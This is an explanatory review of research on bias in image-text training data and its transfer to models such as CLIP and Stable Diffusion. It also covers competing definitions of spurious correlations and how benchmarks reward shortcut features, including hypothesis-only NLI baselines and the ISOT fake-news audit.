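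A relative change of +206% means that a group appears about three times as often as expected (100% + 206% = 306%). If the group makes up 2% of the dataset, it makes up about 6.1% of the crime captions (2% × 3.06).

That figure was for people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern. The increase was 51% for Black people, 20% for Southeast Asian, 19% for Latino and 13% for South Asian people. The shares of White and East Asian people each fell by 22%. Men appeared 57% more often than expected.

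Relative changes can mislead when groups differ in size. A 22% fall takes a group from 60% to 46.8%, a loss of more than 13 percentage points, while the small group in the example above gained about four points. A large group also has less room to grow. Men's share could not triple because they already make up over half of the people with a clear gender label.

A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a victim, a lawyer, a police officer or an actor, rather than someone who committed a crime. The team removed words such as "insane" that do not clearly refer to crime, but kept "battery", which may well bring in some pictures of car parts. The comparison also doesn't test whether the captions are accurate. Even if they were all true, they could give a distorted impression of Middle Eastern people if websites mostly publish photographs of them when reporting on war and terrorism.

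There is some evidence for that explanation. Girrbach and colleagues also had a model write a new description of each person, and looked for topics that appeared with a group more often than chance would predict. These included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants for White women. The method is rough. It linked Southeast Asian people with the programming language Java, because of the island of the same name, and Black women with volcanic eruptions, for no reason the team could identify.

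On a separate measure of tone, captions for pictures of women were more pleasant on average than those for pictures of men. This average hides a harm, because women also got more of the degrading captions. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Yet a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to the captions for women, and many of the highest-scoring captions were pornographic.

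### From captions to models

CLIP has one part that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that a picture and its caption get similar lists, while mismatched pairs get different ones. If "plumber" mostly appears with pictures of men, the model can do better in training by making the word's list more similar to those for pictures of men. Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely the model's associations follow those in the data.

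To measure bias in the data, they found the captions that contained each word for a kind of person. They kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and the data-bias score was the share that showed women. If 900 such pictures for "plumber" showed men and 100 showed women, the score would be 10%. The main test used 2,261 words, each with at least 100 captions, from a list compiled for *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024).

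For CLIP, they measured whether a word c sits closer to pictures of women or of men:

d(c) = (mean similarity of c to women's pictures − mean similarity of c to men's pictures) / standard deviation of c's similarity to all the pictures

Suppose "plumber" has an average similarity of 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.26 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d is −1, meaning the word is more similar to the pictures of men by one standard deviation.

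Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text, so the team tested it differently. They prompted two versions with "a picture of a" plumber, sailor and so on, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and counted how many showed women.

They then fitted a straight line that predicts a model's bias for each word from the data's bias for the same word. R², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which set of pictures the team used to probe the model, and 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

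R² describes differences between words, so it would stay the same if a model made every word more male by the same amount. There are signs of such a shift. Words that appear about equally often with men and women tend to lean male in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion draws mainly men for many words that appear mostly with women in the data. The result therefore does not mean that correcting the captions would remove 60–70% of the bias.

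The study is also correlational, because the team compared existing models and did not train new ones on altered data. The two Stable Diffusion versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that the team assumed to be similar to the dataset it studied. Software assigned the genders in both the dataset and the generated pictures. If it tends to label people in hard hats as men, it will make the same mistake in both, and the data and the model will seem to agree more than they do.

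The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not White. The transfer test therefore doesn't show whether CLIP inherits the most extreme skew in the dataset, which links Middle Eastern people with crime words. Even for gender, the fit was weak among 59 crime words taken alone. Almost all of them lean male in both the data and CLIP, but the strength of a word's lean in the data is a poor predictor of its strength in CLIP.

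The remaining 30–40% of the variation is unexplained. Replacing the line with a curve improved R² by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that indirect links account for some of the unexplained variation. For example, a word may rarely appear with men but often appear beside another word that frequently appears with men. Training could also exaggerate an existing skew.

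### What rebalancing and filtering achieve

Retraining a model on changed data is a better test of cause, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did this with more than 150 CLIP models. They used WebLI, a Google collection of web images. Their algorithm weights each picture so that men and women appear equally often and neither gender is linked to any occupation on a list. It then samples pictures according to those weights, which in practice dropped about 10% of them.

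Models trained on the balanced data were less biased, so the data do cause some of the bias. A lot of it remained, though. In one test, the team showed a newer type of model one picture of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation, such as nurse. They recorded how much more often the model chose one gender. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced this gap as follows:

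| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Between 72% and 88% of the original gap remained, even though the team had also removed links between gender and related items such as briefcases and computers. They included these items because a model can relearn a link indirectly. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, the model may associate cockpits with machines and machines with men, and so still associate pilots with men. The team trained the original CLIP models both with and without this extra step. The step made the models less likely to assume a person was a man when the picture gave no clue to gender, but it weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

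Balanced data in only the last 10% of training was enough to change the model's default gender substantially. Its links between gender and occupations weakened gradually the longer it trained on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A developer can therefore correct the default late in training with little balanced data, but should balance the data from the start to weaken the stereotypes.

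Balancing made the models better at recognising objects but worse at matching captions to scenes with people in them, because the algorithm removed a disproportionate number of pictures of people. When the team also discarded poorly matched captions and used the newer type of model, balancing slightly improved both abilities. Balancing did not make the original CLIP models noticeably worse at telling men from women, so they had not become fairer simply by losing that ability.

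*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports much smaller remaining gender gaps after adjusting CLIP with modified training examples. On one set of tests, the gap fell to between 0 and 0.05, where zero means no gap. On another, it was between 0.07 and 0.34, depending on the method. Adjusting only the part of CLIP that processes pictures worked about as well as adjusting the whole model. The first result is encouraging, but the larger gaps on the second set suggest that it is too early to call the model unbiased.

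Filtering removes degrading content only from the parts of the data that the filter checks. LAION supplies a score for how likely each picture is to be "not safe for work" and recommends discarding pictures that score above 0.5, but the score ignores captions. In Birhane and colleagues' sample of LAION-2B-en, 0.34% of all captions scored as hateful, compared with 0.24% of captions whose pictures passed the filter. Some captions describing sexual violence against women accompanied inoffensive pictures.

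Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both text and image, though they warn that text filters can silence marginalised groups, as blocklists do. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores and let users set the cut-off. This seems sensible, provided users look at the scores, because a developer whose model will illustrate children's stories has reason to be stricter than one who wants stock photographs.

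### Do skewed pictures change what people believe?

The papers that define representational harm mostly leave this question open, but some experiments address it. Guilbeault and colleagues studied the gender associations of thousands of social categories online and found them stronger in images than in text. They then asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to look up occupations on Google. People who searched for pictures afterwards held more gender-biased beliefs about the occupations than people who searched for written descriptions. This is fairly direct evidence of the kind of harm Chien and Danks describe, a change in what people think, although the pictures came from a search engine rather than a model.

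In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Some of them then viewed pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, of which 85% showed White men and 4% showed people who were not White. The others viewed abstract fractals. Only the group that saw the generated pictures chose White men more often afterwards. The comparison with fractals helps to rule out a change that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't show how people would have responded to a realistic mix of managers, which is arguably the more useful comparison for a developer.

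Suggestions in words can also influence people. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits to match their first impressions of strangers' faces, then did the same for new faces with two recommended traits highlighted. Stereotypical recommendations made their choices more stereotyped, while recommendations that went against the stereotype reversed the bias. If generated pictures work the same way, a model that shows a wider range of people could weaken stereotypes as well as avoid spreading them.

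All three studies start from what people see, and none traces a particular skew from a dataset, through a model trained on it, to a viewer. They also cover only occupations and everyday character traits, so they don't show how repeatedly seeing Middle Eastern or Black faces alongside words about crime affects people.

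## What makes a correlation spurious

A model that learns from captions to associate "plumber" with men will learn to associate it with pipes in the same way. Most developers would want the model to keep the association with pipes but not the one with men. Researchers call the unwanted kind of correlation spurious. They use the word in several senses rather than for one fixed mathematical property, and a correlation can be spurious in one sense and acceptable in another.

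### Chance, common causes and the moon

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give two ways this can happen. The correlation may be an accident of the sample, like one between the moon's phase and air quality that disappears with more data. Or a third variable may cause both of the correlated ones.

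Their example of a common cause is also the moon, whose phase affects both how bright the night is and how far the tide rises and falls. Tides are largest around the full moon and the new moon, when nights are brightest and darkest, and smallest around the half moons. The tide and the light are therefore correlated, though neither affects the other. Somebody who measured only the light could still predict the size of the tides fairly well, for as long as the moon keeps its orbit. The statistical definition counts this dependable correlation as spurious, along with the accidental one involving air quality.

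A dataset's makers can also create a non-causal correlation by choosing what to include. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a review dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high ratings in the dataset, even if horror films in general are no better than others.

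Some researchers still use the causal definition. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on AI agents that store records of their past actions, counts an association as spurious if neither variable has a direct causal effect on the other. This standard is clear but hard to apply, because the usual way to test whether one variable affects another is to change the first and see what happens to the second, which is not possible with a dataset alone.

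### Artifacts and the ideal sample

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task.

The paper's example comes from IMDB film reviews, which researchers use to train models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Some reviewers write a score such as "8/10" in the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a score. The model evidently used the score as well as the prose, because deleting the score changed its answer for 9% of the test reviews, and reversing the score, so that 9 became 1, changed its answer for 34%.

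Nobody has the ideal sample, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining a substitute, in which experts carefully label examples drawn from wherever the model will be used. But if the model will be used on IMDB, those examples will contain scores too, and the correlation will remain. The scores count as an artifact only because the researchers assume that the task is to infer sentiment from free text, and no sample of reviews could confirm or refute that assumption.

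Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from a much looser definition, on which an attribute A is an artifact for a label y whenever

P(Y = y | A) ≠ P(Y = y)

Taken literally, this covers the word "brilliant" in a positive review. Their software narrows it by asking a language model for patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task", and by discarding any pattern that appears in too large a share of a label's examples, because it may be part of what the label means. This still requires a judgement about relevance, though the software now leaves much of it to a language model.

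Ravuru and Srivastava also distinguish correlations in the data from those a model uses. They studied MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To test whether a model used a pattern, they removed it from examples without changing the meaning and checked whether the model's predictions changed. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, the language model BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, on six.

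### When every single word is suspect

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, try to do without case-by-case judgement. They argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows about negation and sarcasm and would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if each feature xᵢ, taken by itself, leaves all the labels equally likely:

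p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / number of labels

In a balanced dataset with two labels, half of the reviews containing "amazing" would be negative. Real datasets depart from this balance. Gardner and colleagues model the departure as a person drawing examples from a balanced source but rejecting a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining reviews with that word, the share that are positive is 1 / (2 − r), or 60% if the person rejects a third.

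To test whether such a skew could be chance, they use a standard formula, where p̂ is the share observed, p₀ the share expected and n the number of examples containing the word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For a word found in 400 examples, 60% of them positive where 50% is expected, this gives

z = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4

Chance alone would produce a z of 4 or more about once in 30,000 tries. A z of 4 is therefore strong evidence for a word picked in advance, but weak evidence for one found by searching a whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI, another inference dataset, which has about 28,000 distinct words, so roughly one word would reach 4 by chance. They corrected for this, which raises the threshold to about 5. A word whose examples are 60% positive would need to appear in about 620 examples to reach it.

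A great many words in SNLI did exceed that threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "there". The skews also affected a model trained on SNLI. When the team gave it only one word as input, the 50 most skewed words for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with the 50 least skewed. The team acknowledges that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

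The test measures confidence that a skew exists rather than its size. A word whose examples are labelled positive 51% of the time will count as an artifact if it appears in 62,000 examples. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the skew but makes it easier to detect, so larger datasets will tend to show more artifacts by this standard even if they were collected just as carefully.

It is also unclear why only single words should be suspect. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) constructs a four-example dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data satisfy Gardner's condition. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but longer phrases would raise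 the same problem, and a dataset balanced for every possible combination would leave nothing to learn.

### Pizza, sushi and the word "not"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects more fundamentally that Gardner and colleagues' condition concerns only whether a word is informative, meaning that seeing it helps to predict the label. The condition doesn't address whether the label is invariant to the word, meaning that swapping the word for another would leave the label unchanged. Eisenstein uses a toy language to show that a word can be informative even when the label is invariant to it, and uninformative even when the label is not.

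Every sentence in the toy language names a food and then says something good or bad about it. The number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the writers prefer pizza:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α) / 4 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α) / 4 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α) / 4 |

Half of the sentences are about pizza, so a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α) / 4 divided by 1/2, or (1 + α) / 2. If α is 0.6, that is 80%, which makes "pizza" a good predictor of a positive label. But the label is invariant to the word, since changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentence just as positive.

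For the reverse case, suppose writers can express approval plainly ("is delicious") or by negation ("isn't disappointing"), and disapproval in the same two ways ("is disappointing" or "isn't delicious"). Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences that use the plain form, and β₋ the share of negative sentences that do.

- Negation appears in 1 − β₊ of the positive sentences and 1 − β₋ of the negative ones, so it is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋.
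- "Delicious" appears in β₊ of the positive sentences and 1 − β₋ of the negative ones, so it is uninformative only if β₊ = 1 − β₋.

Both conditions hold only when β₊ and β₋ are exactly one half. In that case, neither "delicious" nor the negation predicts the label by itself. But adding or removing "not" still turns praise into criticism, so the label is not invariant to negation.

People don't talk like that. If they use the plain form for 90% of their praise and 80% of their criticism, a sentence containing "delicious" is positive 82% of the time (0.9 out of 0.9 + 0.2). Gardner's test would then flag "delicious" along with "pizza", even though no annotator has been careless and no group of reviewers has odd tastes. Eisenstein advises worrying about cues that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, which are also the ones most likely to fail elsewhere. A website for sushi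 lovers could easily reverse the link between pizza and praise, while "delicious" will probably keep its meaning.

Gardner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that a developer who just wants accurate sentiment scores should exploit "amazing", and say that the word is a distraction only if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their condition seems better suited to designing a hard test than to deciding which cues a working product should ignore. Eisenstein's alternative also has a drawback, because someone has to know which swaps would leave the label unchanged, and that knowledge comes from outside the dataset.

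Negation remains awkward on either account. Researchers often list it as a spurious cue because "not" predicts the label "contradiction" in inference datasets. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that a model cannot do the task without it. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise that says it compounds over time, and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. They describe each feature with two probabilities:

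- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition is strict, because some context can undo the effect of almost any word, so nearly every feature would be at least slightly spurious.

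### Four grounds for rejecting a correlation

Bell and Wang studied how researchers justify calling a correlation "spurious". They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, drew 200 at random from 713 results, and kept the 49 that were relevant. They then added 16 frequently cited works, for a total of 65. Both read every paper and noted why each paper treated a correlation as bad. They found four grounds, which they call pragmatic frames. Many papers relied on one or more of these grounds without defining "spurious" exactly.

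Under the relevance criterion, a model should use only what bears on the task. Researchers who work with images often assume that the object matters and the background doesn't. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench. The person counts as irrelevant because ImageNet's list of categories includes "tench" but not "angler" or "person". If the list included "angler", the person would be relevant.

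By the standard of generalisability, a correlation is spurious if it doesn't hold in new data. No correlation holds in all conceivable data, so the standard means little unless researchers specify which new data matter. For example, a model that works on photographs from another city may fail on photographs from another continent. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify this.

Under the human-likeness criterion, a model should rely on the cues a person would use. Some researchers object, for example, to models that recognise animals by the texture of their fur, because people rely mainly on shape. But visual perception varies between cultures more than psychologists once thought, and developers of medical software often want it to detect things that doctors miss.

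Under the harmfulness criterion, a model should avoid correlations that hurt people, even if they are real and stable. Much online abuse mentions minority groups, so the word "gay" can help a model detect toxic comments, but a model that relies on it will also penalise harmless remarks by gay people. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women. Researchers treat this link as spurious because it involves gender, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does much representational harm.

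The survey doesn't report how common each ground is, and Bell and Wang do not claim that their list is complete. The list is most useful for exposing disagreements that are easy to miss when people just call a correlation "spurious".

### The hospital marker

Bell and Wang introduce their four grounds with a case from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of the scans had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

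The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking scans by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, scored 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test data. Much of the apparent skill of a model trained on both hospitals came from telling them apart, since it scored 0.931 on the combined data but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone.

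An experiment supports that reading. The team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new scans from the same hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data there included only 39 pneumonia cases.

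Technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of an X-ray to show left from right, and how they do this varies between hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that a network they had trained to identify the hospital used the marker, though most regions of the image were enough for it to do so without the marker. This network was separate from their pneumonia model, which people often describe as having learned to read the marker. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, later trained networks to tell four X-ray datasets apart. The best was about 99% accurate with the top corners blacked out, and almost as accurate when given only the heart and lungs. Covering the marker would therefore not hide the hospital. The four grounds have to be applied to anything in the image that identifies the hospital, and they lead to different conclusions.

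**Relevance.** The hospital is irrelevant if the task is to say whether an X-ray shows signs of pneumonia, but it may be relevant if the task is to say whether the patient has the disease. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and history as well as the scan. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and where patients are treated is some evidence of how ill they are. But part of the gap between the hospitals is irrelevant to both tasks, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

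The link does not generalise to Indiana, so a developer who wants to sell the model to other hospitals should reject the link. If only Mount Sinai and the NIH will use the model, the link holds until one of them changes its patients, scanners or labelling method.

**Human-likeness.** A radiologist uses the marker to tell left from right and would never diagnose pneumonia from it. However, the radiologist may well know which ward the patient is on and take that into account, so the objection is more to how the model obtained the information than to the information itself. Requiring human-likeness would also rule out a genuine sign of pneumonia in the lungs that was too faint for people to see.

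**Harmfulness.** Suppose each hospital uses the scores to decide which of its own scans a doctor should read first. If the model only adds a fixed amount to every Mount Sinai score, the order within each hospital stays the same and no patient waits longer. But if the two hospitals share one queue, an NIH patient with pneumonia could end up behind healthy patients from Mount Sinai. In either arrangement, a buyer could do harm by taking 0.931 as a measure of how well the model reads lungs.

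The conflict is sharper for chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The disease leads to the drain, so the link is causal. It probably holds in most hospitals, and a radiologist who saw a drain would draw the same inference. But a model that looks for drains will miss patients who haven't been treated yet, and they need a diagnosis most. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older model with an AUC of 0.940 on scans with drains and 0.770 on scans without. When they tested MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text, the gap was smaller, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. But three of the five scans labelled "no drain" that they checked by eye contained one, so the true gap is uncertain.

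Whether a correlation is causal does not determine whether a model can usefully rely on it. A drain is causally linked to the condition it treats, yet a diagnostic tool that relies on seeing the drain can be useless, while moonlight predicts the tide well without causing it.

### If it depends on what the developer intends

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user wants. An auditor can therefore find a correlation in a dataset before any model exists, but can't call it spurious without knowing what the model is for. For the same reason, a dataset's makers can't promise that it will be free of spurious correlations in every future use. They can report what the labels correlate with, such as the hospital, scanner or ward, and leave each user to decide which of those correlations are acceptable.

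Developers need to say more about the task. An intensional definition such as "given a chest X-ray, output whether the patient has pneumonia" describes the input and output but not the evidence the answer may be based on. Adding "from signs visible in the lungs" would settle most of the argument about the hospital. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a similar step in a checklist for developers, which is to use clinical expertise to flag things that could not plausibly cause an outcome but may accompany it because of how a hospital works.

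Software can help with the search for spurious correlations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method for finding candidate correlations in the changes that extra training makes to a model, but a person must still make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether each one is worth removing.

Once a developer has said that the model should work in Indiana, whether it does is a question of fact, so spuriousness is not a matter of taste. But the developer's intentions are a poor guide to harm. A lender that is happy to use anything predictive would have no spurious correlations by its own standard, yet its applicants could still have good reason to complain. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to let people with differing interests, including the intended users, help define the tests that a model must pass. That seems right for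 any model whose mistakes mainly affect people who had no part in building it.

Deciding which correlations are spurious is even harder for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot list every task in advance. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" Without any context, a model should name the current president, which requires having learned to associate the office with a name. If the user is asking about the first season of *The West Wing*, the right answer is Josiah Bartlet, and the same association interferes. Removing that association from the training data would fix the answer about the show, but the model could no longer answer correctly when there is no context.

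## How datasets reward shortcuts, and how shortcuts are found and removed

Ordinary training and testing can reward a model for using a correlation even when the developer has decided that it is spurious. Training favours the rules that get the most labels right, and the usual test measures accuracy on more data of the same kind. Researchers call a decision rule a shortcut if it scores well on a dataset but fails when conditions change.

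### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of cows, 95% of them standing on grass, and 500 of camels, 95% of them standing on sand. A model could tell the animals apart by background, which would get 950 photos right, or by shape. Suppose shape gets only 920 right, because some animals are far away or half hidden.

Training will then favour the background, even in a model that has learned both rules. If the rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 122 photos, and the background rule is right on 76 of those. Unless the model can detect when a shape is hard to make out, it does best on this dataset by following the background rule whenever the two conflict. The background rule's advantage depends on where people happened to take the photos. If 90% of the animals stood on their usual ground, the shape rule would be more accurate by two percentage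 points.

| Test photos | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training photos | 95% | 92% |
| Half of each animal on each background | 50% | 92% |
| All backgrounds swapped | 5% | 92% |

The developer will probably test the model on photos held back from the same collection. About 190 in every 200 of these show the usual background, as in the training photos, so the background rule scores 95% again and still looks better than the shape rule. The other ten would reveal the shortcut, because the rule gets them all wrong, but they lower its overall score by only five points.

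*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so a model that uses only the background scores 50%.

### Why simple features tend to come first

A model may favour the background even when the shape rule would score higher, because training tends to pick up some features sooner than others. Lim and colleagues analysed this mathematically for a very simple kind of neural network. In their account, the error that remains on a feature after t steps of training is proportional to

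e^(−ηλt)

Here η is the size of each adjustment, and λ is larger for features shared by large groups of training examples. If ηλ is 0.1 for the background and 0.01 for the shape, then after 30 steps 5% of the error on the background remains, compared with 74% of the error on the shape.

The dominant feature also keeps more influence over the finished model if the examples within each group vary. If all the photos of cows on grass were nearly identical, the size of that group would no longer matter. Lim and colleagues proved these results only for the simple network, but saw a similar pattern in experiments with more realistic ones. On Waterbirds, the features with the largest λ responded mainly to the background.

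In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied the same problem with artificial data, which let them control how hard each feature was to learn. In one set-up, each example was a string of +1s and −1s, and the label depended only on whether the number of −1s in ten particular positions was odd or even. The same rule applied to four other positions was easier to learn and agreed with the label 90% of the time.

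The network learned the true rule more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or matched the label more often. With an unlimited supply of new examples, it eventually learned the rule even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay led to worse results. After learning the true rule, the network still represented the shortcut, mostly in neurons separate from those used for the rule.

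But networks do not always learn simple features first. Qiu and colleagues also tested rules that a network learns in stages, and found that it learned the shortcut and the true rule at the same time. This is a problem for repair methods that train a model briefly and then give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, on the assumption that it has learned only the shortcut. These methods can fail completely if the model's early mistakes are not the exceptions to the shortcut.

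### Hiding part of each example

A developer who suspects a shortcut can train a model on only part of each example. If this partial-input baseline does well, a model can guess the labels without doing the task. For the cows and camels, the developer could remove the animals from the photos and test how well a model identifies them from the scenery.

The method became well known through natural language inference, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), crowd workers for the SNLI and MNLI datasets were shown a premise and asked to write three hypotheses, one for each label. Workers paid to write many sentences fall into habits, such as adding "not" to produce a contradiction.

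In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Guessing among the three labels would score about a third, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets. Adam Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets the same year, and on six of them a model given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label.

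*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) applied the test to a harder task. Each example gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

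The language model BERT reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% average of people untrained in the task. Given only the two warrants to choose between, without the argument, its best score was still 71%. When only one of the two warrants contained "not", that warrant was correct 61% of the time across the whole dataset but only 52% of the time in the test portion, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

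Niven and Kao then added a copy of each test example with the claim reversed. When the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other warrant is correct, so every pair of warrants appears twice with opposite answers. A model that uses only the warrants must score exactly 50%. BERT's median score was 50% and its best was 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension", which is fair for this task, though the dataset had only 1,210 training examples.

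Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the writing habits that create shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested classifiers trained only on SNLI's hypotheses. The BERT classifier scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4, so GPT-4's contradictions may resemble those written by crowd workers and be even more predictable.

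Labels in deliberately difficult data are harder to guess, but a low partial-input score is not enough to show that a dataset is good. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) was collected to defeat existing models. On its later rounds, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6% and 41.5%, while a model that saw both sentences scored 43.3% and 43.0%. These scores give almost no evidence that the full model used the premise.

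### Fake news with the source attached

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits ISOT, a widely used collection of true and false news articles. Its 21,417 real articles all come from one news agency, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Text classifiers routinely score above 98% on ISOT.

Verma measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fake articles a classifier catches with the share of articles it labels fake that really are fake. A classifier given only each article's subject category scored 1.000, because no category contains both real and fake articles. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a standard random test set, 19.4% of the articles also appear word for word in the training set.

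Removing all three giveaways only lowered the score from 0.9935 to 0.9814. A classifier still scored 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most predictive words, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 0.933. The remaining signal was spread thinly across the writing. All the real articles come from Reuters, so a classifier can do well by recognising the agency's house style, and deleting a short list of words would not prevent this.

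When Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others, the simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 on familiar subjects to 0.807 on new ones. Most of that drop came from a change in the proportion of fake articles. With the proportion held constant, F1 on new subjects was 0.943. DistilBERT, a more capable language model, scored higher than the simple classifier on familiar subjects (0.999) but much lower on new ones (0.689 with the proportion held constant). This weakness was not visible in its validation score of 0.9995, which was measured on held-back articles about familiar subjects.

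Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate dataset of short political claims. The classifiers ranked false claims above true ones only 54 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is less decisive than Verma says, because a model trained on whole articles would probably struggle with single sentences anyway. The perfect score from subject categories is stronger evidence against the benchmark, because it involves no change of format.

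### Visual questions without the pictures

Many current benchmarks for models that accept images ask multiple-choice questions about a picture. Withholding the picture is an easy partial-input test, and recent models do surprisingly well on it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answering 960 questions scored 49 to 60% without the image and 57 to 94% with it. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only scores of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions in many subjects.

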